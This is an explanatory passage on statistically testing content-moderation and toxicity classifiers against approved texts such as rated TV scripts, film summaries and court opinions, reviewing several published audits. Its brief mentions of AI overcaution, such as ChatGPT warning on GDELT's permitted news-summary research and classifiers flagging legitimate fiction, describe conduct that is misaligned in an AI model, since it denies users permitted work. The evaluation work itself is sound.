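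GPT-4o lost so much recall because its scores were coarse. It gave only 10 different scores across all the emails, and Claude gave only 11. Emails with the same score pass or fail together, so no threshold gave GPT-4o a false positive rate just under 1 percent. When the researchers averaged three GPT-4o scores for each email, the number of distinct scores rose to 105, and recall reached 73.2 percent at a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. BERT, a much smaller and older model that they had trained for the task, gave 1,176 distinct scores and lost almost no recall.

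The stronger successors to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o won't necessarily give finer scores. The 2026 paper *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested a classifier that reasons before giving its verdict. It found that 99.8 percent of the classifier's scores were at zero or one, and that the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Developers should check how many different scores a classifier gives before promising a very low error rate.

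### Many passages from few books

The sample sizes above assume independent texts, but passages from the same book share an author, a subject and often a cast of characters. If a classifier wrongly flags one page of a war memoir, it will probably flag others.

Researchers who study students in the same class or patients of the same doctor face this problem too. They use a "design effect" to convert a clustered sample into an equivalent number of independent observations:

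effective sample = number of passages ÷ (1 + ρ × (m − 1))

Here m is the number of passages from each book, and ρ is the within-book correlation. ρ is 0 if passages from the same book are no more alike than passages from different books, and 1 if the classifier always treats passages from the same book the same way.

Suppose a corpus has 3,000 passages, 50 from each of 60 books, and the correlation between passages from the same book is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 49 = 5.9, so the 3,000 passages provide as much information as about 508 independent ones. If the classifier flags none of them, the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 0.6 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if all 3,000 were independent.

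Taking more passages from the same books barely helps. Even an unlimited number of passages from those 60 books would be worth at most 600 independent ones (60 ÷ 0.1). But 3,000 passages from 1,000 books, three from each, would be worth 2,500.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations in practice are between 0 and 0.2, but they vary widely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on tests of language models. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the questions were equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. For another reading test, the correct standard error was just 10 percent larger.

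Testers should therefore estimate the correlation from their own corpus. If the classifier has flagged nothing, they can temporarily lower the threshold until there are enough flags to compare books. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation directly, but Bowyer and colleagues found that these are also unreliable in small samples.

Adjusting for the design effect also doesn't restore the guarantee for order-statistic thresholds, which Tong and colleagues proved only for independent texts. A safe alternative is to draw one passage at random from each book. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) studies this approach for conformal methods and recommends repeating the draw several times to use more of the data. A single draw from each of 60 books gives 60 passages, which is just enough for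 a cap of 5 percent but far too few for 1 percent.

### When approved texts break the policy

So far, every flag has counted as a mistake. But some approved texts really do violate the classifier's policy, and a good classifier will flag most of them. The flag rate then combines wrong flags with right ones:

flag rate = (1 − e) × false positive rate + e × detection rate

Here e is the contamination, and the detection rate is the classifier's recall on the violating texts. Rearranging gives:

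false positive rate = (flag rate − e × detection rate) ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose a classifier flags 12 percent of a corpus, 5 percent of the texts violate the policy, and the classifier detects 90 percent of those. Correct flags then make up 4.5 percent of the corpus and incorrect flags 7.5 percent. Dividing 7.5 by the 95 percent of texts that are acceptable gives a false positive rate of 7.9 percent.

The formula is standard for imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses it to estimate how common something is when the test's error rates are known, but here the false positive rate is unknown, and usually e is too.

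A high flag rate is hard to interpret without a value for e. If the detection rate is 90 percent, a flag rate of 12 percent could mean a false positive rate of 12 percent with no contamination, 3.3 percent with 10 percent contamination, or zero with 13.3 percent contamination. A low flag rate is far more informative because it limits how high the false positive rate can be. The flag rate is a weighted average of the false positive and detection rates, so the false positive rate can't exceed it as long as the classifier flags violating texts more often than acceptable ones. A classifier that flags 0.1 percent of a large corpus therefore wrongly flags at most about 0.1 percent of the acceptable texts, whatever the contamination. Comparing the decisions of several institutions is one way to estimate e, but reading some of the flagged texts is more direct.

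### Auditing the flags by hand

Suppose the tester draws 200 flagged texts at random, and readers check each one against the classifier's written policy. They find that 125 of the flags, or 62.5 percent, are wrong under that policy. Since the classifier flagged 12 percent of the corpus, wrongly flagged texts make up about 7.5 percent of the corpus.

The false positive rate is 7.5 percent divided by 1 − e, so it must be at least 7.5 percent. The audit also shows that e is at least 4.5 percent, because correct flags alone make up that share of the corpus. If the classifier caught every violating text, e is 4.5 percent and the false positive rate is 7.9 percent. If it missed as many as it caught, e is 9 percent and the false positive rate is 8.2 percent. Contamination, which made a large difference to the estimate before the audit, now has little effect on it.

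The size of the audit matters more. With 125 wrong flags out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 56 to 69 percent, so wrong flags make up between 6.7 and 8.3 percent of the corpus. A few flagged texts chosen for convenience wouldn't allow this calculation, and neither would an audit that reports no count, like the one by Zaratiana and colleagues.

The result also depends on the readers. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label chatbot responses against a written safety policy. The annotators' agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 in the Twitter study. Some flagged texts will be borderline under any policy, so testers can calculate the error rate twice, first counting those flags as right and then as wrong.

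An audit against the written policy finds only classification errors. If the other 4.5 percent of the corpus counts as policy gaps instead of contamination, the classifier's overreach could be as high as the original flag rate of 12 percent. It's best to report both numbers.

### Contamination and the threshold

Contamination causes a different problem when a developer uses the corpus to set a threshold. Suppose 5 percent of the texts violate the policy and all of them score higher than any acceptable text. A threshold set to flag 1 percent of the corpus would then flag no acceptable texts, but it would miss four-fifths of the violating ones.

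Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect on software that looks for unusual images. They capped the false positive rate at 1 percent, using reference sets with 5 percent contamination. Across six datasets, the actual rate averaged only 0.4 percent, and clean reference sets would have nearly doubled the number of detections.

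Deleting the highest-scoring images unread removed acceptable images along with the contamination, which lowered the threshold too far and raised the false positive rate to 3.6 percent. When the researchers instead labelled the 50 highest-scoring images by hand and removed only the real contamination, the false positive rate was 0.8 percent and detections rose by 79 percent. For a harm classifier, this would mean reading the highest-scoring approved texts before setting the threshold. The random audit is still needed to estimate the error rate, because the highest-scoring texts aren't typical of all flagged texts.

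### The harmful texts that must go with them

A developer can get a perfect result on any approved corpus by raising the threshold until the classifier flags nothing. The false positive rate is then zero for every group, and adding more approved texts would not reveal the problem. Neyman-Pearson methods don't prevent this either, because a cap on false positives doesn't limit missed harm. In an example from *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) using COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the method kept one error rate under its 25 percent cap while the other was well above 25 percent.

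The test therefore also needs texts that the classifier should flag, and testers should report the detection rate on them at the same threshold used for the false positive rate. When testers compare two classifiers, they should first adjust the thresholds so that both have the same false positive rate, as Jabarian and Imas did with AI-text detectors.

People have to label the set of harmful texts against the classifier's policy. An institution's rejected or adults-only texts can't substitute for this set, because many of them contain nothing the policy forbids. The set also needs enough examples of each kind of harm to calculate separate detection rates. Otherwise a classifier could score well overall by catching every slur while missing every set of instructions for a weapon.

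The harmful texts should also resemble the approved ones in length, style and subject. If the approved texts are novels and the harmful ones are short chatbot prompts, a classifier could separate them by length alone. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a useful example, XSTest, which combines 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones with 200 unsafe prompts. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes two collections that go further by pairing harmful and harmless prompts, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. For an approved corpus of thrillers, the equivalent would be to pair a scene in which a character builds a bomb with a version of the same scene that contains working instructions.

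The harmful set has to be large too, because the rule of three applies to missed harm. A classifier that caught all 200 of XSTest's unsafe prompts could still miss up to 1.5 percent of similar prompts.

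## Rated film and television scripts

Two audits, published in 2024 and 2025, tested moderation services on texts from American film and television. Both relied on age ratings to show which texts were acceptable.

### What a US rating promises

Film ratings come from the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group of the major Hollywood studios. A board of parents watches the finished film and chooses the rating they think most American parents would give it: G, PG, PG-13, R or NC-17. A producer who dislikes the rating can appeal, or cut scenes and submit the film again.

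Television networks rate their own programmes under guidelines that the industry introduced in 1997, and an industry board handles complaints. A network may prefer a lower rating because some advertisers avoid adult shows. A television rating is therefore weaker evidence than a film rating.

Film and television ratings warn parents about a work but don't certify it as safe. PG-13 means that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. TV-14 gives a similar warning for children under 14, and TV-PG does so for younger children. TV-MA is for adults. Most American parents would probably let a 15-year-old watch a TV-14 show, but ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, so a TV-14 rating doesn't cover 13-year-old users.

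### The audit of 81 real scripts

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, asked whether ChatGPT's content filter would let it write popular television. They began with the 100 shows on a 2019 list of the most-watched series and collected up to three summaries of each first-season episode, 1,392 episodes in all. The summaries ranged from a sentence or two to a scene-by-scene account. They replaced most characters' names with labels such as "Character A" to make the models less likely to recall the real episode.

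GPT-3.5 then wrote two scripts from each summary, and GPT-4 wrote one. For comparison, the researchers found real scripts, nearly all of them pilots, for 81 of the shows. They sent everything to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text in several harm categories and flags it if any score exceeds its category's threshold. Because the scores for the same text varied slightly from run to run, they ran each generated script 20 times and each real one 60 times.

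| Scripts | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 81 | 69.1% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

Among the real scripts, the endpoint flagged 50 percent of those rated TV-PG and 71 percent of those rated TV-14. The sample is small. The endpoint flagged 56 of 81 scripts, or 69.1 percent, with a Wilson interval of 58 to 78 percent. The TV-PG figure is even less certain because most of the 100 shows are for older viewers.

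Flagged text also wasn't always blocked. In late 2023, ChatGPT showed an orange warning for some violations and left the text visible, but for others it showed a red notice and hid the text. The endpoint's yes-or-no flag doesn't distinguish between the two. Sorelle Friedler, one of the researchers, told Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024) that 69 percent of the real scripts wouldn't make it through the filters, which goes further than the data. GPT-4 rarely refused to write. When the researchers searched its responses for phrases such as "cannot fulfill", they found 43 responses, 34 of which still included a script.

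### Thresholds and violence

OpenAI didn't publish the endpoint's thresholds, so Mahomed and colleagues inferred them. For each category, the threshold had to lie between the highest score that didn't produce a flag and the lowest score that did. Proebsting and colleagues, who ran the 2025 audit, did the same for a later version of the endpoint. Where the two bounds were far apart, the table gives the range.

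| Category | 2023 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Hate | 0.34–0.57 | 0.40 |
| Threatening hate | 0.05–0.12 | 0.11 |
| Self-harm | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.20–0.45 | 0.27–0.28 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Sexual content | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24 | 0.32 |
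| Violence | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Graphic violence | 0.77–0.86 | 0.71 |

The two violence categories had the highest thresholds in the 2023 version, yet violence caused far more flags than anything else. The five shows with the largest share of flagged GPT-3.5 scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, all known for their fights. Real scripts also scored fairly high for sexual content and harassment. Animated shows had high harassment scores, which makes sense because the group includes *South Park*.

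### How much of the 69 percent is length?

Script length may explain why real television appears far more harmful than anything GPT writes in these results. The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, about 20 times the average of 576 words for generated scripts in a trial of the final prompt.

Suppose the endpoint flags a script whenever it would flag any 576-word passage in it. Suppose also that each passage has an 18.6 percent chance of a flag, the same as a GPT-3.5 script, and that the passages are independent. The chance of a flag on a 20-passage script is then:

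1 − (1 − 0.186)^20 ≈ 0.98

Length alone could therefore raise the flag rate from 18.6 percent to about 98 percent, well above the 69 percent that the researchers found. For a 69 percent rate, the endpoint would have to flag only about 5.7 percent of passages, so on these assumptions real television is milder, page for page, than the scripts that GPT-3.5 wrote to imitate it.

Independence is as strong an assumption here as it was for passages from the same book. The audit's numbers give a rough idea of how much this assumption matters. GPT-3.5 wrote four or six scripts for nearly every episode. If the flags on those scripts were independent, about 62 percent of episodes would have had at least one flagged script, but only 46.6 percent did. Passages from the same script may be even more alike. Still, six independent passages would give a flag rate of 71 percent, so length could explain the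 whole gap even if the 20 passages were equivalent to only six independent ones.

The calculation also assumes that one bad passage is enough to flag a script. Mahomed and colleagues don't say whether they split the real scripts before sending them, and there is little evidence of how the endpoint handled long text. In a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input*, a user recalled that earlier documentation had described the endpoint as splitting long text and reporting the highest score. That would fit the assumption, but the user didn't work for OpenAI, and the thread was about the version after the one in the audit. OpenAI's *text-moderation* page for that version lists a maximum of 32,768 tokens, enough for a typical script in one piece, though the page labels it as a limit on output.

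Some users of OpenAI's endpoint apply the one-bad-passage rule themselves, as HaloGuard's developers do. For example, a software library from RageAgainstThePixel splits long text into overlapping chunks, sends each to the endpoint and stops at the first flag.

The difference in the number of runs may have widened the gap. In a pilot test, the researchers counted a script as flagged if any of its 20 runs produced a flag. If they used the same rule for the headline figures, each real script had three times as many chances to be flagged as a generated one. This would affect only scripts close to a threshold.

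A better comparison would cut the real scripts into passages of about 576 words and report the share of passages flagged. The study's data and code are public, so the test would be easy to run on a current endpoint.

### Scripts from unofficial websites

The real scripts may also differ from the episodes that the networks rated. Mahomed and colleagues collected them from fan sites, script libraries and document-sharing services. They checked each script against a summary of its episode, but acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee the scripts' accuracy. That check would catch a script from the wrong episode, but it would probably miss an early draft of the right one.

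Even an accurate script can be harsher or milder than what viewers see. A stage direction may describe a wound that the camera barely shows, or reduce three minutes of combat to "they fight".

### Using ratings to label plot summaries

Proebsting and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing plot summaries of popular English-language films and television episodes. They used two cutoffs for an acceptable rating:

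- **PG-ok** counts a summary as acceptable if the film is rated G or PG, or the episode TV-PG or lower.
- **PG-13-ok** also accepts PG-13 films and TV-14 episodes.

The set of summaries excludes unrated works and those from before the current rating systems. Together with an OpenAI test set, the summaries form a collection of 23,722 mostly longer texts. Four older datasets supplied another 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments and posts.

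The audit covered five services. Three are separate moderation tools: OpenAI's endpoint, Google's moderation service and Perspective. The fourth, Llama Guard, is a version of Meta's Llama language model trained for moderation. The fifth was Claude, Anthropic's general model, used with a moderation prompt that Anthropic had published as an example.

On the short texts, the false positive rate was about 20 percent for OpenAI and Llama Guard and 60 percent for Claude. On the longer texts, the rate was much lower for all three. The table shows those rates and, for each service, the group with the highest speech suppression ratio (1 is parity). The ratios for Google and Perspective use median scores.

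| Service | False positive rate, longer texts | Worst-treated group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3% | Men | 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | 6% | Non-Christian religions | 2.35 |
| Claude | 8% | Men | 2.96 |
| Google | Scores only | Non-Christian religions | 3.58 |
| Perspective | Scores only | Men | 1.22 |

Claude wrongly flagged about 25 percent of the acceptable longer texts about men, which may be due more to their plots than to a bias against men. The researchers identified films about men partly through Wikipedia's categories for films about kings, princes and brothers, and stories about kings tend to involve wars. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the extra flags to identity alone, because the groups' stories differ in other ways.

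The services were also more likely to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions for hate, and texts about both gay and straight people for sexual content. One of the older datasets puts different identity words into the same short phrases, which helps separate the effect of identity words from the effect of plot. OpenAI's endpoint still had a ratio of 3.59 for LGBT terms on that dataset, so the words themselves caused some of the flags.

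### Results by rating and length

Some of the ratios are very high when broken down by rating. For short summaries of episodes rated TV-PG or lower, OpenAI's ratio for texts about Christians was 78, based on a single wrong flag among 64 summaries. The ratio is so high because OpenAI's endpoint almost never flagged summaries in this rating group. One in 64 is 1.6 percent, and dividing by 78 gives an overall false positive rate of 0.02 percent, or about one summary in 5,000.

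The same arithmetic, applied to other counts in the paper, gives approximate overall rates under the PG-13-ok labels:

| Texts | OpenAI | Claude | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short television summaries | 0.3% | 5% | 8% |
| Long television summaries | 9% | 14% | 4% |
| Film plots | 7% | 7% | 0.1% |

OpenAI's rate was about 30 times higher for long television summaries than for short ones, and medium-length summaries fell in between at 1.4 percent. This supports the suspicion that length inflated the 69 percent figure for real scripts, but the comparison doesn't isolate length, because long summaries also describe more scenes and fans may be more likely to write long summaries for action-heavy shows.

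Llama Guard showed the opposite pattern. When Proebsting and colleagues accounted for identity group and type of dataset in a regression, OpenAI and Claude were still more likely to wrongly flag longer texts, and Llama Guard was still less likely to. Testers therefore need to measure the effect of length separately for each classifier before correcting its flag rate.

The rates also depended on which ratings counted as acceptable. OpenAI's rate for short television summaries rose from 0.02 to 0.3 percent when TV-14 episodes were included, and Claude's rate for film plots rose from about 0.5 to 7 percent when PG-13 films were included. For these texts, most of the disagreement between the raters and the two services was therefore over works for teenagers.

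### Is a flag on TV-14 violence a mistake?

OpenAI's guide defines the "violence" category as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for fiction. A TV-14 script in which a detective finds a body fits that definition, so a violence flag on it is a policy gap. The guide's example of the endpoint's output is for a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. OpenAI evidently considers that result correct.

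The wording of other categories leaves more room for classification errors. "Hate" covers content that expresses, incites or promotes hatred, so a racist villain's lines in a drama that condemns him arguably fall outside it. "Sexual" covers content meant to arouse, which describes only some love scenes. "Self-harm" includes depictions, so even a careful episode about suicide could violate the policy as written.

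Llama Guard's rules in the 2025 audit were narrower than OpenAI's. Its prompt prohibited helping people plan violence or encouraging them to commit it, but explicitly allowed discussion of violence. Claude's prompt instructed it to block text "promoting" violence. If all three services flag the summary of a murder mystery, the flag results from a gap in OpenAI's policy but is a classification error by the other two.

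Proebsting and colleagues read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring longer texts for each service. Violence was the most common theme for OpenAI (29 texts), Claude (32) and Google (30). For Llama Guard, 34 of the 50 fitted none of the researchers' categories, and many seemed harmless. Llama Guard flagged one in which a grumpy zoologist has a nanny arrested for taking three ducklings from a park, though no reasonable reading of its policy supports that flag.

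Mahomed and colleagues report no similar check of their flagged scripts. Since violence was the main cause of the flags, most of the 69 percent was probably a policy gap.

### OpenAI's endpoint since the audit

Within weeks of the 2024 audit, OpenAI replaced the version the researchers had tested. The researchers' early tests of the new version showed major changes, but they could no longer run the old one to compare. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down that whole line of text-only models on 27 October 2025 and recommended a newer model, omni-moderation. In November 2026, omni-moderation wasn't on OpenAI's list of models due for retirement.

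Omni-moderation accepts images as well as text and adds two categories for advice on committing crimes. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the model's average precision as 0.875 for violence and 0.950 for sexual content. Those tests date from September 2024. The public datasets that OpenAI names consist largely of tweets, comments and forum posts, and none is a collection of scripts or other fiction. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 81-script test on omni-moderation, so its flag rate on real television is unknown.

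OpenAI hasn't narrowed its definition of violence, but it now tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. Whoever builds the application therefore decides how to treat fiction. A screenwriting tool could ignore the violence score and still block sexual content involving minors, while a homework app for children might block both. OpenAI also warns that a chatbot's refusal can be flagged just for discussing harmful content.

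OpenAI's rules for its chatbots are separate from the endpoint's categories and allow writers more. The 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how the models should behave, barred erotica and extreme gore except where the context made them appropriate, such as in creative, historical or news writing. A chatbot that follows this rule can write a gory battle scene that the endpoint would correctly flag as graphic violence.

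### Broadcast news

News programmes in the United States carry no age rating, but they raise the same problem. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, reports in *ChatGPT Experiments* that ChatGPT displayed a content warning when the project used it to summarise a Russian news broadcast. Such warnings could make routine work difficult for researchers who study propaganda, and GDELT worried that users might lose their accounts after repeated violations.

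This is only one case, and the programme's airing on Russian television is poor evidence that it was harmless, because state broadcasters can approve incitement. The better argument against the warning is that GDELT wanted to study the broadcast, which is a reason to permit the summary whatever the original contained.

### A finer scale than a single rating

A single rating is a crude label for a whole episode. An episode may be rated TV-14 for one stabbing, several jokes about sex or constant swearing, and networks don't always add the letters that indicate the reason. A classifier may therefore flag a TV-14 script for content unrelated to its rating.

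British regulators have a more detailed scale for language. Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator, has commissioned research in which members of the public judge individual words and discuss how context affects them. The 2016 edition graded words as mild, medium, strong or strongest, and considered how acceptable they were before and after 9 pm, when British channels may start to show adult material. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), which rates films, also consults the public and allows mild bad language at PG, moderate at 12A and strong at 15.

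A tester could put words of each grade into otherwise identical lines of dialogue and check whether a classifier's scores rise with the grades. If a mild word scores higher than a strong one, no threshold can pass the mild word and flag the strong one. The test would also show where the current threshold falls on the public's scale. For example, a classifier that flags mild words would block dialogue that British channels broadcast in the afternoon.

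These grades measure offence, not harm, and a word's grade can depend on who says it and to whom. They also cover only language, so they can't show whether a classifier should flag a murder scene.

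## Court records and quoted harm

Unlike rating boards and publishers, courts release most of their records without first deciding whether the content is acceptable, because the public is entitled to see how judges reach their rulings. A murder file describes the wounds, and a judge who rules on a threat usually has to say what the threat was. Those passages are in the record because they matter to the case, without anyone having had to find them harmless.

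Pile of Law, Henderson and colleagues' collection, contains lawyers' briefs and exhibits as well as judges' opinions. An exhibit can be almost anything the parties are arguing about, and in one copyright case the exhibits include entire books. A tester who downloads everything on a court's docket will get the judges' writing mixed with whatever the parties filed.

### What courts remove

US federal courts keep details such as dates of birth, bank account numbers and the names of children out of public filings. Judges can also seal a case or let someone sue under a pseudonym such as Jane Doe, as they generally do for people who say they were sexually assaulted. The rules differ from court to court, but they mostly protect the people in the case and do little to spare readers a description of the assault.

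A model can learn some of these practices from the records. The US Board of Immigration Appeals publishes some decisions under the applicant's full name and others under initials. Henderson and colleagues trained a small model to predict which decisions use initials, and it reached an F1 score of about 80 out of 100. They then gave it short biographies with one added sentence. The model was more likely to recommend initials if that sentence said the person had been tortured or was seeking asylum, and less likely if it mentioned a crime. Federal regulations make a similar distinction, so the published decisions do reflect a consistent judgement about harm. But that harm is the exposure of a vulnerable person, which has little to do with hate or violence.

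Professional rules bar judges and lawyers from overtly biased speech, which is the closest thing to a ban on toxic language. Most violations are spoken or happen outside court, so written opinions should contain less of this language than courtroom speech. The rules cover only what judges and lawyers say in their own voice, so a judge can spell out a slur that a witness heard, and judges commonly do. Elected politicians aren't bound by these rules. The US House of Representatives can leave offensive remarks in its record, and removing them requires the House's permission. Transcripts of congressional hearings are therefore weaker evidence of classifier overreach than court opinions, although both are public records.

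### Use and mention

The ban on epithets depends on a distinction philosophers draw between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that London is crowded uses the word "London", while someone who says that "London" has six letters mentions it. Reporting what another person said is also a mention, so when a supervisor calls an employee a slur and a judge writes it down, the supervisor uses the slur and the judge mentions it.

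*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists legal disclosures among the settings in which people have to quote harmful statements. A judge could write "a racial slur" instead of the word itself, but then a reader couldn't tell how serious the insult was, and the case may depend on that.

Quoting reduces only some kinds of harm. An insult or a threat is harmful because the speaker means it, so a judge who reports it does much less damage, though some people object to seeing a slur in print at all. Instructions for making a bomb work equally well when quoted. A classifier may therefore be right to ignore quoted insults, but ignoring quoted instructions would be a serious flaw.

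### Four filters and three sentences

In 2022, Henderson and colleagues ran four toxicity filters on sentences from US Supreme Court opinions. Two of them, Perspective and Detoxify, score toxic language in general. Profanity-check looks for offensive wording, and Toxigen tries to detect subtler hostility towards minority groups. The researchers printed the scores for sentences from three cases about race:

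| Case | The sentence | Profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | Says that only minorities need shielding from discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | Describes a law that made interracial marriage a felony | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | Rules that a free Black person descended from slaves is not a citizen | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

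Toxigen's score for *Hunter* is hard to defend under any policy. The sentence insults nobody, and the Court was explaining why minorities need the law's protection more than the majority. *Loving* is a better example of a real disagreement. The Court set out Virginia's law to strike it down, so whether a flag is a classification error or a policy gap depends on how the policy treats quotations.

The filters disagreed on far more than these three sentences. Across the Court's history, their agreement was very low after correcting for chance, though it was higher for recent opinions than for old ones, probably in part because the filters were trained mostly on modern writing. Detoxify and Perspective may have agreed more than other pairs because they seem to have been trained on similar data, so a flag from both is not independent evidence.

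Old-fashioned language can't explain all of the high toxicity ratings, because some came from a fairly recent period. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of sentences that the filters rated as probably toxic jumped in civil rights cases. The Court was dismantling official segregation at the time, and Henderson and colleagues think many of the opinions quoted racist laws before striking them down.

They also measured each opinion by one of its worst sentences, the one that scored higher than 97.5 percent of the others. In civil rights cases, these scores started to rise in the late 1940s. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended official segregation in schools, the sentence scored 0.535 on Perspective. A developer who discarded every document containing a sentence that scored above 0.5 would discard *Brown*.

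The researchers didn't count how many of the high-scoring sentences were quotations, so their explanation is plausible but untested. The filters may instead have been reacting to the names of racial groups, which are hard to avoid in a civil rights opinion. Perspective had a known weakness of this kind. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that early tests by Perspective's developers found that it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Reading a random sample of the flagged sentences would show how many were quotations and how many merely named a group.

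### Misses as well as false alarms

All four filters gave the sentence from *Dred Scott*, one of the most notoriously racist decisions in American history, a lower score than the sentence from *Loving*, so no threshold on any of them would flag *Dred Scott* and pass *Loving*. At a threshold of 0.51, all four would flag *Loving* and only Toxigen would flag *Dred Scott*. Raising the threshold to protect civil rights opinions would make matters worse, because the *Dred Scott* sentence would pass before the *Loving* sentence did.

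The three sentences show a problem with the simplest version of the approved-text test, which counts every flag as a mistake. The Supreme Court issued *Dred Scott* with its full authority, so the test would give a better score to a classifier that missed it than to one that flagged it. The researchers chose the sentences as illustrations, so they can't provide an error rate.

Whether the low scores are errors depends partly on what the filter is for. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, calls a comment toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it would probably make people leave a conversation. The sentence from *Dred Scott* denies citizenship to a whole class of people in calm, formal prose. A filter that looks for rudeness could reasonably give it a middling score, so catching dehumanising statements would require a different filter.

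A tester can deal with *Dred Scott* by using only modern opinions, or by having people label which passages use harmful language and which only mention it. Labelling is more work, but it would also supply the closely matched harmful texts that the test needs.

### Two more sentences on each side

If a classifier flags a quotation because the input lacks the context that identifies it as one, including the surrounding text should help. Henderson and colleagues rescored the 5,000 sentences that Toxigen had rated most toxic, this time including the two sentences before each one and the two after. On average, the scores fell by 55 to 57 points out of 100.

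This looks like a classifier that understands context, but the examples in the paper suggest otherwise:

| Passage | Researchers' label | Sentence alone | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge's remark that Chinese people are too different to become citizens | Use | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| A remark that expert witnesses are the worst kind of liar | Use | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| The laws under which the Lovings were convicted | Mention | 0.82 | 0.40 |
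| An argument about public aid to religious schools | Ambiguous | 0.77 | 0.01 |

The quoted law kept by far the highest score, while the score for the remark about Chinese people fell almost to zero. A classifier that used the context correctly would have lowered its score most for the quoted law. The judge who made the remark was objecting to segregated railway carriages, but did not retract the remark in the surrounding sentences. The researchers picked that remark by hand and drew the other three examples at random, so the table is only suggestive.

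A simpler explanation is that Toxigen gives a passage a single score, so one hostile sentence may count for less when four ordinary ones surround it. Choosing the sentences for their high scores probably contributed too. Some of the 5,000 highest scores will be flukes, such as the one for the sentence about religious schools, and almost any change to the text would lower those.

A fairly easy way to separate these explanations from real understanding is to surround each sentence with four dull sentences from an unrelated opinion. If the score falls as far as it does with the original context, the classifier isn't using the context to interpret the sentence. A tester should also check whether scores fall further for mentions than for uses.

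A low flag rate on long documents can be misleading because of dilution. HaloGuard is more likely to flag longer texts, but a classifier like Toxigen may do the opposite and pass a long opinion whatever it contains. Inserting a plainly hateful sentence into some of the opinions would show whether the classifier still catches it.

Perspective has a different problem with long texts. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. Someone who sent it a whole court opinion would mostly have been testing the title and the names of the parties. The Supreme Court experiment largely avoided this by scoring individual sentences.

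### Facebook and the Declaration of Independence

Even an official text can lose its context when someone posts it online. Shortly before 4 July 2018, the *Liberty County Vindicator*, a small Texas newspaper, posted the Declaration of Independence on Facebook in 12 parts. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook's software blocked one part, which lists grievances against the British monarchy, as hate speech. The paper's managing editor, Casey Stinnett, suspected that the phrase "merciless Indian Savages" was the cause.

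According to Snopes, Facebook employees reviewed the post, decided that the software had missed the context of the phrase, and restored the post a day later. PolitiFact gave a "half true" rating to a claim that Facebook had censored the Declaration, and noted that the company had called the removal a mistake.

By Facebook's own account, this was a classification error. But Stinnett reasonably admitted that a good deal of the passage "could be thought hateful". In the Declaration, the phrase is sincere. The newspaper was reproducing a historical document for a national holiday, which is closer to mentioning the phrase than using it, but a bare excerpt gives a classifier few signs of that. The software would have had to recognise the source to classify it correctly.

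A modern language model can easily recognise the Declaration of Independence, which will have appeared many times in its training data. The same model might flag an obscure pamphlet from 1776 that contains the same phrase, so passing famous documents is weak evidence that a classifier can handle historical writing.

The case also shows how much the flag rate depends on the unit of text. Facebook blocked one of the 12 posts, or about 8 percent. If a tester treated the Declaration as one document and counted it as flagged when any part was, the rate would be 100 percent.

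### What happened to the filters

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stay active only until 31 December 2026 and that the company won't help users move to a replacement.

Even before the shutdown, nobody could count on reproducing the 2022 scores, because Jigsaw retrained the model without telling users which version they were getting. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study that used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of test prompts. The number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49 percent. An audit of approved texts would be equally vulnerable to retraining. To preserve some record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

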